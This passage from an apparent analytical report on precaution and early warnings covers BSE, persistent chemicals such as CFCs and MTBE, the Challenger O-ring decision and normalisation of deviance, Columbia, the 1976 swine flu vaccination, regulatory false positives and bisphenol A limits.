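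When BSE appeared in British cattle, the officials responsible were mainly concerned with animal disease and farming. They thought the chance of it passing to people was acceptably small. The favoured explanation was that cattle had caught it from feed containing the remains of sheep with scrapie, a similar brain disease, and people had eaten sheep for centuries without apparent harm. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the likely cause of a new human brain disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which has since killed about 180 people in Britain.

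Medical researchers had reason to be less confident, because they had shown in the 1960s that kuru, a fatal brain disease in Papua New Guinea, could infect chimpanzees, and they suspected that people caught it by eating dead relatives at funerals. The European Environment Agency also compares Britain with the United States, where officials with the same evidence about scrapie in the mid-1970s considered a link with human disease possible and kept infected sheep out of food. Nobody has shown that scrapie harms people, so that rule may have been unnecessary. But a British official who had treated the question as open would have had good reason to keep cattle brains out of food from the start.

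British officials were also slow to test their own explanation. Experiments on whether scrapie could infect cattle began only in 1996, ten years after the discovery of BSE. In 1979, an official commission had recommended minimum standards for the plants that turned carcasses into feed, but a new government dropped the idea as a burden on industry. The European Environment Agency concedes that the standards might not have prevented the epidemic.

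### Novelty, persistence and spread as warning signs

Consulting more professions helps when one of them has the answer. For cases like CFCs, the European Environment Agency suggests treating novelty, persistence and wide spread, which CFCs share with MTBE and PCBs, as warning signs.

Persistence is the most important of these, because it determines how much of a substance will remain after people discover a problem. If a gas lasts *T* years in the air on average, and factories release *E* tonnes of it a year for *t* years, the amount that builds up is

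*E* × *T* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*T*))

Suppose factories release 700,000 tonnes of a gas each year for 13 years, the time between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and then stop. If the gas lasts one year on average, about 700,000 tonnes will have built up, and more than 99 per cent of it will be gone within five years. If it lasts 100 years, roughly the lifetime of one common CFC, about 8.5 million tonnes will have built up, and 61 per cent of it will remain 50 years later. The same delay therefore does far more damage with a persistent gas, whatever kind of damage the gas turns out to do. In 1975, a year after the first warning, Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed that CFCs also warm the climate.

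The three signs give mixed results when applied to products whose harm is now well established:

| Product | New to nature? | Slow to break down? | Spreads widely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PCBs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MTBE | Yes | Yes, in groundwater | Yes |
| Leaded petrol | The additive was, but lead was not | Yes, the lead remains | Yes |
| Asbestos | No | Yes | Mainly through products |
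| Cigarette smoke | No | No | Mainly indoors |
| DES | Yes | No | No |

The three clear successes are the chemicals from which the editors drew the signs, so they are weak evidence that the method would work on others. The results also depend on the exact wording of the criteria. The editors also suggest screening for persistence together with bioaccumulation, the tendency to build up in living tissue, which would identify PCBs but miss CFCs and MTBE because neither builds up much in the body. The European Union's 2006 chemicals law adopted a similar combination when it allowed regulators to restrict "very persistent and very bioaccumulative" substances without proof that they were toxic.

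Nobody could have applied the signs to BSE, because the infectious agent was unknown. The public's disgust at feeding animal remains to cattle was a better guide. The European Environment Agency thinks avoiding the practice would at least have limited the epidemic.

The failure over DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, is harder to excuse. The drug was new, but it left the mother's body within days and did not spread through the environment. It did lasting damage because it acted on a foetus whose organs were still forming, and cancers appeared in daughters some 15 to 20 years later. Regulators could add exposure before birth as a fourth sign, but that would put every medicine for pregnant women under suspicion, including those that save lives.

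More ordinary questions would have worked better for DES. In 1938 the French researcher Antoine Lacassagne reported breast tumours in mice given the drug. After the disappointing trials of 1953, patients would have lost little by giving it up, so even a small suspicion of harm should have been enough for doctors to stop using it in pregnancy, without having to foresee a cancer in the next generation.

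### The cost of suspecting too much

Many useful products would show all three warning signs. Plastic pipes and silicone sealants are made of materials unknown in nature, and people buy them because they last. The European Environment Agency does not estimate how many harmless products show these signs, and without such an estimate nobody can say how accurate the method is. A ban on everything that raised suspicion would also have kept CFCs out of refrigerators in 1930 and left families with ammonia and sulphur dioxide as refrigerants.

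Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës ask, without settling the question, whether persistence alone should lead to restrictions or only to a thorough search for possible harm. A search in 1930 would not have saved the ozone layer, because the relevant chemistry was not yet understood, but it might have led someone to measure CFCs in the air well before Lovelock did. Regulators could also have distinguished between uses. A sealed refrigerator keeps most of its CFCs for years and uses them in place of a known poison, whereas a spray can releases all of its gas and has substitutes. Limiting only uses like spray cans would have cost little even if CFCs had proved harmless.

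A 1998 study for California, summarised by Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës, valued the cleaner air from petrol additives such as MTBE at $14 million to $78 million a year and the cost of treating contaminated water at $340 million to $1.48 billion. By the test used earlier for leaded petrol, regulators should have withheld MTBE if they thought the chance of such contamination was above 23 per cent, using the figures most favourable to the additive, or above 1 per cent, using the least favourable. Cheaper water treatment would raise those thresholds. But the study also found that petrol without any such additive could give the same air benefits at the lowest cost, so Californians would have lost very little by withholding MTBE even if the suspicion had been wrong.

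## The Challenger space shuttle and warnings from a company's own engineers

Unlike the water chemists who could have warned about MTBE, the engineers who warned about the space shuttle's booster rockets worked for the company that made the product. They told their managers months before one of the boosters destroyed Challenger.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, including the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission, led by former secretary of state William Rogers. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold back hot gas. Most of the details below about the joint and the meetings come from that report.

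### A joint that opened under pressure

Morton Thiokol, a company with a plant in Utah, built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two O-rings in each "field joint" between them. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the first ring into the gap between the metal parts and seal it, with the second ring as a backup.

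In 1977 engineers tested a booster case by filling it with water at high pressure. The metal parts of the joint bent away from each other instead of towards, so the gap widened just when the ring had to fill it. Thiokol did not expect this to cause serious problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed, and wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The first mentioned the danger of "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo.

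On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded 0.053 inches of a primary O-ring, one of the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints. Nobody had expected the gas to reach the rings, but officials did not mention the damage at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle and that nobody could rely on the backup ring. NASA's rules required a reliable backup, so headquarters waived the requirement the following March, days before the next launch. Many managers still believed that the backup ring would nearly always work.

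After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber from a ring. A laboratory test had shown that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Managers treated the difference, about 5 per cent, as a safety margin and approved the next flight, accepting that the rings might erode again.

### The coldest flight and Boisjoly's memo

In January 1985 a shuttle took off after unusually cold nights, with its joints at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas got past the first ring in two field joints. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, found that the grease between the rings was as black as coal. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made such leaks more likely but that the condition was acceptable. For NASA's top-level review, managers cut an 18-page analysis to one page that did not mention temperature.

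Thiokol then tested how well a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a real launch, Thiokol was confident in the second ring's seal only for the first 0.17 seconds after ignition. The tests therefore gave the engineers a physical reason to fear the cold, in addition to the evidence from one bad flight.

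In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first of its two rubber O-rings had never sealed. Hot gas had eroded 0.171 inches of that ring, almost twice the supposed maximum, and had begun to erode the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", which required managers to deal with the problem before each flight. He waived it for each of the next six flights. The officials above him who approved launches did not know about the constraint.

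On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He warned that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that failure would mean "loss of human life". He asked for a team to work on the seals at once. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalled that his boss stamped the memo "company private" and that few people saw it before he read it to the commission.

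The memo got him a team, but not enough help. On 1 October Bob Ebeling, who managed Thiokol's work on the booster's ignition system, began a report with "HELP!" and complained that people were delaying the team "by every possible means". In Memos by Thompson and Boisjoly (1985), Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the booster's structure, proposed thicker metal shims and slightly thicker rings as quicker fixes while the company worked on a better joint. Thompson later told the commission that the thicker rings would not fit safely in the joints assembled at the factory, and that some colleagues feared quality inspectors would confuse two nearly identical sizes.

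On 19 August managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials at NASA headquarters on every earlier case of the damage. The managers called the lack of a good second seal in the field joint "most critical", but concluded it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission judged that the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next launch.

In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the joint had not been fixed. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it". NASA's staff recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy later called that entry a mistake.

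### The eve of the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted that the temperature at the launch site in Florida would fall to about 20°F overnight. Ebeling called a meeting of Thiokol's engineers, and that evening they held a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Lund recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight.

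The managers questioned Boisjoly's evidence. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak at 53°F had been much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. By his own account, he may have said that the limit might force NASA to wait until April.

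Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, but both gave up when they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision among themselves. At about 11 p.m. one of them told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

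In an ordinary review, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund, who had changed his mind, said much the same, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The burden of proof had moved to those who feared harm, as it had with leaded petrol, but Lund said he did not realise this until several days later. The engineers could not have met such a demand, because they claimed only that cold made the seals more likely to fail, by an amount they did not know.

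### The flights missing from the comparison

The engineers had better evidence than they used. Seven earlier flights had come back with damaged rings in their field joints, and the temperatures of those joints had been 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The people at the conference compared these flights with one another, which made the damage seem to happen at almost any temperature. They did not compare them with the flights that came back undamaged. The commission's records show how much difference that makes:

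| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with damaged field-joint rings |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

The table leaves out one warm flight because its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature had made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be a random selection from the 23. There are 245,157 ways to choose seven flights from 23, and 969 of them include the four coldest, so chance alone would produce this pattern about one time in 250. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the line between cold and warm comes from the same data.

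In early 1984, NASA had also switched to higher-pressure air when testing the joints for leaks. The air blew holes in the protective putty that let hot gas reach the rings. All four cold flights came after this change, so the test could have caused the damage instead of the cold. But of the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage, compared with only two of the 11 warm ones.

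Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, analysed the same 23 flights in 1989. They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with something else, in this case temperature. If *p* is the probability that any one of the six first rings in a shuttle's field joints suffers damage, and *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their estimate was

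log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

The equation gives a probability of about 3 per cent at 75°F and 26 per cent at 53°F. At 31°F, the commission's figure for Challenger's joints, it gives 82 per cent, or about five damaged rings out of six. This estimate is very uncertain because no earlier shuttle had launched within 22 degrees of that temperature. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one damaged ring to all six.

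A damaged ring did not usually destroy a shuttle, so the three also estimated the probability of a catastrophic failure. They put it at 13 per cent or more at 31°F, compared with about 2 per cent if NASA had waited for 60°F. No one at the conference had these figures, which depend on further assumptions about how damage spreads from the first ring to the second. But the engineers could have seen the pattern without a regression by graphing all the flights, and the Rogers Commission found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had done so.

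Delaying the launch would also have cost much less than an accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, cites an estimate that recovering from the Challenger disaster cost $12 billion. Reducing the risk from 13 to 2 per cent would have saved about $1.3 billion on average, not counting the lives of the crew. Even a tenth of that benefit would probably have justified waiting for a warmer day.

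### Pressure from above, or danger made routine

The Rogers Commission blamed poor communication and the pressure Thiokol was under. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the verdict as a failure to prevent a predictable accident.

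There is good evidence that Thiokol's managers were under pressure to approve the launch. The company's original booster contract was worth an estimated $800 million, and Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the work to a competitor. Lund said he had never before heard such objections from Marshall. The company then changed its advice in half an hour, without any new evidence about cold. Mason said the managers had noticed that rings with 0.125 inches cut out of them still sealed, but that test did not show whether stiff rubber would seal, which was the engineers' concern.

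In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the launch a mistake rather than misconduct. She had expected to find managers breaking rules to meet a schedule, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. But when she read the commission's documents in the National Archives, she found that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and had consistently followed it.

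Vaughan called this pattern the "normalisation of deviance". Each time the rings behaved in a way the design did not allow, engineers investigated, found an explanation and judged the risk acceptable. The shuttle flew again and returned safely. Managers then compared the next case of damage with the last one they had accepted, rather than with the original requirement of no damage. After several rounds, they accepted damage that would have alarmed them at the start. Vaughan adds in *System Effects* that many parts of the shuttle had unexpected faults on every mission, so a worn ring did not seem like a sign of disaster.

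A telephone call on the night before the launch fits her account especially well. At about 11.30 p.m. Mulloy told Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle programme, that storms might stop ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the argument about the seals that had just ended. NASA's launch criteria covered the weather in the recovery area but set no limit on the temperature of the joints, so Mulloy thought that the seals were a matter for his own level of management. The commission rightly saw this as a failure of communication, but Mulloy was following the procedure as he understood it. The launch director later said that he would have stopped the launch if he had known of Thiokol's advice, though hindsight may have influenced his answer.

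Even Boisjoly had accepted some of the damage. He told the commission that tests of the second ring had made him comfortable with flying in normal conditions, but he opposed launching in cold that nobody had experience with. Ray, however, had objected to the joint since 1977, and Ebeling believed by late 1985 that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the problem. So the managers who approved flights had come to see the danger as routine, but some of the people who understood the seals had not.

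Vaughan's theory better explains the years of flights with damaged rings, while pressure better explains Thiokol's reversal. The two causes also worked together, because managers who had come to regard the joint as safe saw the engineers as making a new claim and asked them to prove it.

Past success was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every flight had carried a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of 24 safe flights would still have been 0.98²⁴, or about 62 per cent. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to that of a Russian roulette player who survives one turn and decides that the next must be less dangerous.

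*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites Vaughan to argue that people knew the risks behind many famous disasters but did not act on them. It warns that AI developers likewise focus too much on testing models and too little on the organisations that build and use them. The warning about organisations is reasonable, but "knew the risks" is too simple for Challenger, because the managers who approved the launch had heard about the damage and sincerely believed it was acceptable.

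### Columbia and the return of old habits

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds into the flight and damaged the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers worried about the impact, but managers decided it was not a threat.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes, as it had once accepted damaged O-rings. The design did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, yet NASA treated repeated strikes as a maintenance problem and called them "in-family", meaning within past experience. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers set a deadline for dealing with the problem, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. Nobody tested what such a piece would do to the front edge of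 a wing.

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint, moved management of the shuttle programme to headquarters and created a safety office there. But the new office never got the direct authority over safety that the Rogers Commission had recommended. In the decade before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power, while managers still tried to keep to a demanding schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that by 2003 schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about unexpected faults had all returned.

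This supports Vaughan's theory, but less independently than it may appear, because she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, according to a footnote in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). That chapter also rejects Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, on the grounds that a player knows he may be about to die, whereas NASA's managers did not think they were taking such a risk.

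Before the Challenger accident, engineers had written increasingly urgent memos about the O-rings, but the board found no similar series of warnings about the foam before Columbia's last flight. Better treatment of worried engineers might have saved Challenger. It would have done less to stop the years of foam strikes, because almost everyone at NASA had stopped worrying about them. To stop the strikes, someone would have had to compare each one with the original rule that no foam should hit the shuttle.

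## False alarms and the 1976 swine flu vaccination

In 1976, American health officials responded to a warning about swine flu by trying to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. Critics of precaution fear such false positives at least as much as the EEA fears false negatives.

### Thirteen patients at Fort Dix

In January 1976, many new recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with fevers. One man refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight march and died. Most of the sick had an ordinary strain of flu, but laboratories found a swine flu virus in samples from five soldiers, including the man who died. The virus was similar to the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

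*Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that the virus killed one soldier and put 12 others in hospital. None of the nine patients whom investigators interviewed had recently been near pigs, and blood tests suggested that about 230 recruits had caught the virus, so it was clearly passing between people. But nobody isolated it outside Fort Dix, and it seems to have disappeared from the base in February.

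Officials could not be sure that the virus had gone for good. The health secretary who took office in 1977 asked Richard Neustadt, a professor of government, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, to review what followed. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they explain that hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to the virus. Its surface proteins also differed from those of the flu then circulating, and experts believed that such a change always led to a pandemic. Many also thought that pandemics occurred roughly once a decade. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher, had just predicted another in the *New York Times*, based on the dates of the last three.

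### How a possibility became a forecast

Advisers to the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody gave a figure at the meeting. They agreed that companies should make enough vaccine for everyone. According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), there was little time because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and would soon slaughter the roosters.

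One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of using it, but got no answer. CDC staff had already rejected storage because an injection took two weeks to give protection, and air travellers could spread flu across the country faster than that.

David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo asking for a single decision to make the vaccine and give it to everyone. He described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March, after hearing from Sencer, the health secretary David Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Neustadt and Fineberg think Mathews had doubled the deaths of 1918 because the population had doubled. Five days earlier, estimates had put the chance of widespread swine flu at 2 to 20 per cent, and no new evidence about the virus had emerged since.

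President Ford announced the programme on 24 March, and Congress provided $135 million.

### Forty million vaccinations

The next evidence was reassuring. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms and the other two had none. The programme continued, but manufacturers would not release the vaccine until the government accepted liability for side effects, which Congress arranged in August.

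Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks three people over 70 had died shortly after injections at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. The deaths were almost certainly a coincidence. A CDC official pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died on any given day. At that rate, more than 100 of every million people that age would have died within a day of a harmless injection.

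A real side effect appeared in November, when a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The CDC showed no interest in an isolated case. Denton Peterson, a state vaccination official, searched medical journals and found earlier cases that had followed flu vaccination. Within a week he had reports of three more patients, one of whom had died. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter of the EEA's second volume, gives a rate of one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with less than one per million among unvaccinated people.

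The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg say that more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, while Sencer and Millar say 45 million. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the risk at one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 vaccinations, which would mean about 450 cases among 45 million people. Neustadt and Fineberg estimated one death per two million, or about 20 deaths. Investigators could trace every new swine flu case directly to pigs except one in Missouri.

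### The official review and its critics

Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that Ford had wanted to protect the public, not to win votes. They blamed experts' overconfidence in theories based on little evidence, and doctors' eagerness to make politicians "do right". They also thought officials had decided more in March than they needed to. The deadline for eggs applied only to making the vaccine. Officials could have made it, planned how to distribute it and waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, before vaccinating anyone.

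Sencer and Donald Millar, who both helped run the programme, replied that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. They pointed out that after an outbreak at an army camp in early 1918, influenza did not become widespread until late summer, so a quiet spring and summer did not guarantee safety. Kilbourne also continued to defend immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

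The decision to buy the vaccine was easy to justify. The 1957 pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion, and a 2 per cent chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $140 million, slightly more than Congress provided. By the test *pL* > *C*, even the most doubtful advisers had reason to order the vaccine if it would prevent nearly all of the damage. With a 20 per cent chance of a pandemic, it would have been worth buying even if it prevented only a tenth of the damage.

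Injecting people was a different decision, because it exposed them to unknown side effects and nobody could undo it. By October the country had gone about eight months without a second outbreak, so a pandemic was presumably less likely than in March. Neustadt and Fineberg seem right that officials should have decided separately whether to start vaccinating. Waiting was still risky, because nobody had tested the claim by some sceptical state officials that they could vaccinate everyone within two months of a new outbreak.

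### Sorting 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner looked for other cases in which governments had acted against a danger that wasn't there. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 alleged examples, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation.

They define a regulatory false positive as a case in which regulators acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. They sorted all other cases into five classes. The counts below come from their full list.

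| Class | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which critics called harmless but which damaged mountain spruce forests |
| Still open | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Never regulated | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, where critics considered accidents but not waste |
| One risk traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism |
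| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American products containing it had to carry a warning. Scientists later found that it causes cancer in rats through a mechanism that appears not to occur in people.

Food irradiation uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects. In 1968 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon because animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found such food safe at the doses it considered, and the FDA allowed irradiated spices in 1983. Hansen and Tickner counted the alarm as a false positive only for consumers, because they found no similar evidence that the process was safe for workers.

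Southern corn leaf blight is a fungal disease that badly damaged the American maize crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more maize in 1971 to make up for expected losses, but the blight did much less damage that year, probably because of the weather.

Only saccharin and irradiation involved restrictions on a product or technology, which is what critics of the precautionary principle usually complain about. The response to blight was to plant more of a familiar crop. The response to swine flu was to give tens of millions of people a new vaccine, which someone worried about untested products could have opposed on precautionary grounds.

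### Are false positives rare?

Four cases out of 88 is less than 5 per cent. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but a count of complaints cannot show this. Every weak complaint that critics add to the list lowers the percentage without making regulators more accurate. The list also omits needless rules that nobody wrote about.

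The count does show that critics' lists are unreliable. The 28 real risks include PCBs, damage to the ozone layer, and lung cancer from passive smoking. But to find out how often precaution is mistaken, researchers would have to follow every warning or every precautionary rule to its outcome, much as they do when counting drug safety signals.

The count is also weak evidence of how common false positives are, because 32 cases are still open. Of the 32 cases classed as either real risks or false positives, four, or about 13 per cent, were false positives. If all the open cases also proved to be needless regulation, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, since some of the suspected risks will probably prove real and regulators did not act on all of them.

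Some of those cases may stay open because the substance was regulated. Once a substance is banned, researchers can no longer study people who use it, and companies have less reason to pay for safety tests. The sweetener saccharin stayed on sale and became one of the most tested substances in the food supply. The United States banned another sweetener, cyclamate, around 1970 after tumours appeared in rats. In 1985 a National Academy of Sciences committee found that the evidence did not indicate that cyclamate by itself caused cancer, but the FDA kept the ban. Hansen and Tickner list the cyclamate case as open.

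The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, objected in an article for Cambridge Network that "high confidence" was the reviewers' subjective judgement. It also complained that needless fear of the MMR vaccine had left children unprotected. The Alliance wrongly said that Hansen and Tickner had classed the vaccine as an open case, but it was right that a false alarm can do harm even if it leads to no regulation. British health authorities kept recommending the vaccine, but vaccination rates fell because parents were frightened.

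### The case against precaution

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that many environmental scares had little evidence behind them, and that societies become safer by trying new things and correcting their mistakes. One of his best examples is Times Beach, a small Missouri town that the federal government bought out in 1983 because a contractor had sprayed its roads with oil containing dioxin. Vernon Houk, the official who had recommended evacuation, said in 1991 that it had probably been unnecessary.

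Hansen and Tickner class Times Beach as a real risk. Dioxin is dangerous, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed its most toxic form as a human carcinogen in 1997, but that doesn't show that emptying the town was a proportionate response. A rule can be far too strict even if the hazard is real, and Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false positive excludes such rules. They accept that people will disagree about which rules are excessive.

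The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected more broadly that precaution against one danger often creates another. His examples include the delay to good drugs and opposition to nuclear power, which can lead to more coal being burned, and coal smoke also kills people. Both Sunstein and Wildavsky discussed DDT, an insecticide that harms wildlife but also kills the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

Hansen and Tickner treat such trade-offs as a separate problem from overregulation. That is a reasonable way to sort cases, but it leaves the harm that most worries Sunstein out of the count. Their better answer is that careful regulators can often reduce both dangers. In 1978 American officials continued to allow nitrites in bacon but limited the amount and required an additive, such as a form of vitamin C, that stops them from forming carcinogens. Within a year after government monitoring began, nearly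 all bacon had no confirmable levels of those carcinogens, and the nitrites still protected against botulism. An international treaty similarly restricts DDT but lets countries use it against malaria.

They also give reasons to expect few false positives. Courts and cost-benefit rules already make it hard for regulators to act on weak evidence, and some companies routinely call any warning exaggerated. They concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they published their criteria so that others could repeat the exercise.

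### What mistaken precaution costs

The federal government spent more than $100 million on the swine flu programme, and states and cities about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation. The CDC also lost some of the public trust it would need for its next warning. But the programme also led to a national system for monitoring disease and to research on Guillain-Barré syndrome. Hansen and Tickner count such discoveries as benefits of false positives, although the government could have paid for the same research without vaccinating anyone.

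The cost of limiting irradiation is harder to estimate. One estimate was that irradiating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year, but many shoppers avoided irradiated food even when it was legal. Better hygiene could also have prevented some of the same illnesses.

Hansen and Tickner suggest that people can quickly notice and correct overregulation. The swine flu programme ended after 11 weeks because the CDC was monitoring side effects and doctors could report patients who had become paralysed. But the saccharin warning lasted 23 years, until 2000. The harm from limiting irradiation is also harder to notice, because someone who gets food poisoning from chicken that a company could have irradiated is more likely to blame the cook than the limits.

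## How the warnings the EEA issued in 2013 have fared

Hansen and Tickner could judge their 88 alleged false alarms using later evidence, as could the EEA's historians with asbestos and leaded petrol. Nine chapters in the 2013 report lacked that advantage because they warned about dangers that scientists still disputed or that were still growing. Research from the 13 years since can show whether those warnings were right. In the report's summary, the EEA admitted that it had "very little direct hindsight" about the newest technologies.

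The 2013 warnings are a fairer test than the histories, but an imperfect one. The EEA chose subjects that already worried people, several authors had spent years on one side of the dispute, and some of the dangers were well documented by 2013.

Each warning is scored on how firm it was, what the evidence shows in 2026, and whether governments, mainly in Europe, acted on it. "Supported" means most major reviews now conclude that the harm is real. "Not supported" means researchers looked for the harm in good studies and mostly did not find it. "Open" means competent bodies still disagree or nobody can tell yet. The count excludes the 2013 chapters on climate change, which was already well established, and on floods and ecosystems, which mostly cover monitoring and management.

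### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used to make hard, clear plastic and the linings of food cans. In the 1930s, British scientists looking for an artificial oestrogen found that BPA acted like a weak version of the hormone. It never became a medicine, but manufacturers began making plastic from it in 1957. In 1993 a Stanford University team found an unknown oestrogen in its experiments and traced it to BPA leaking from plastic dishes. Gies and Soto point out in *Bisphenol A* that official and industry programmes for finding dangerous chemicals had been running for more than ten years and had missed BPA.

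They argued that BPA harmed rodents at doses that overlapped with what people take in, and that governments should end its use wherever people come into close contact with it through food or the environment. They thought regulators had missed the danger because standard tests start with high doses, on the assumption that lower ones do less harm. But a small amount of a hormone may stimulate a system that a large amount shuts down, so a medium dose sometimes has the greatest effect.

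Gies and Soto also accused the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of relying on a handful of studies in a standard format and disregarding more than 800 others. In 2006 EFSA had raised the tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can safely consume every day for life, to 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. It cut the figure to 4 micrograms in 2015. In April 2023, after considering many more academic studies, it cut the figure to 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times lower.

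EFSA based the new limit on mice in which BPA had increased the share of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation. Other agencies objected. A joint report by EFSA and the European Medicines Agency (EFSA and EMA, 2023) lists where the two differ, including on what counts as an adverse effect and whether a change in these cells is a sound basis for a limit. The change is an intermediate step that may or may not lead to disease. Germany's risk assessment institute proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times EFSA's, based on evidence that BPA lowers sperm counts in rodents. The toxicology consultancy bibra reports that the British government's toxicology committee adopted the German limit.

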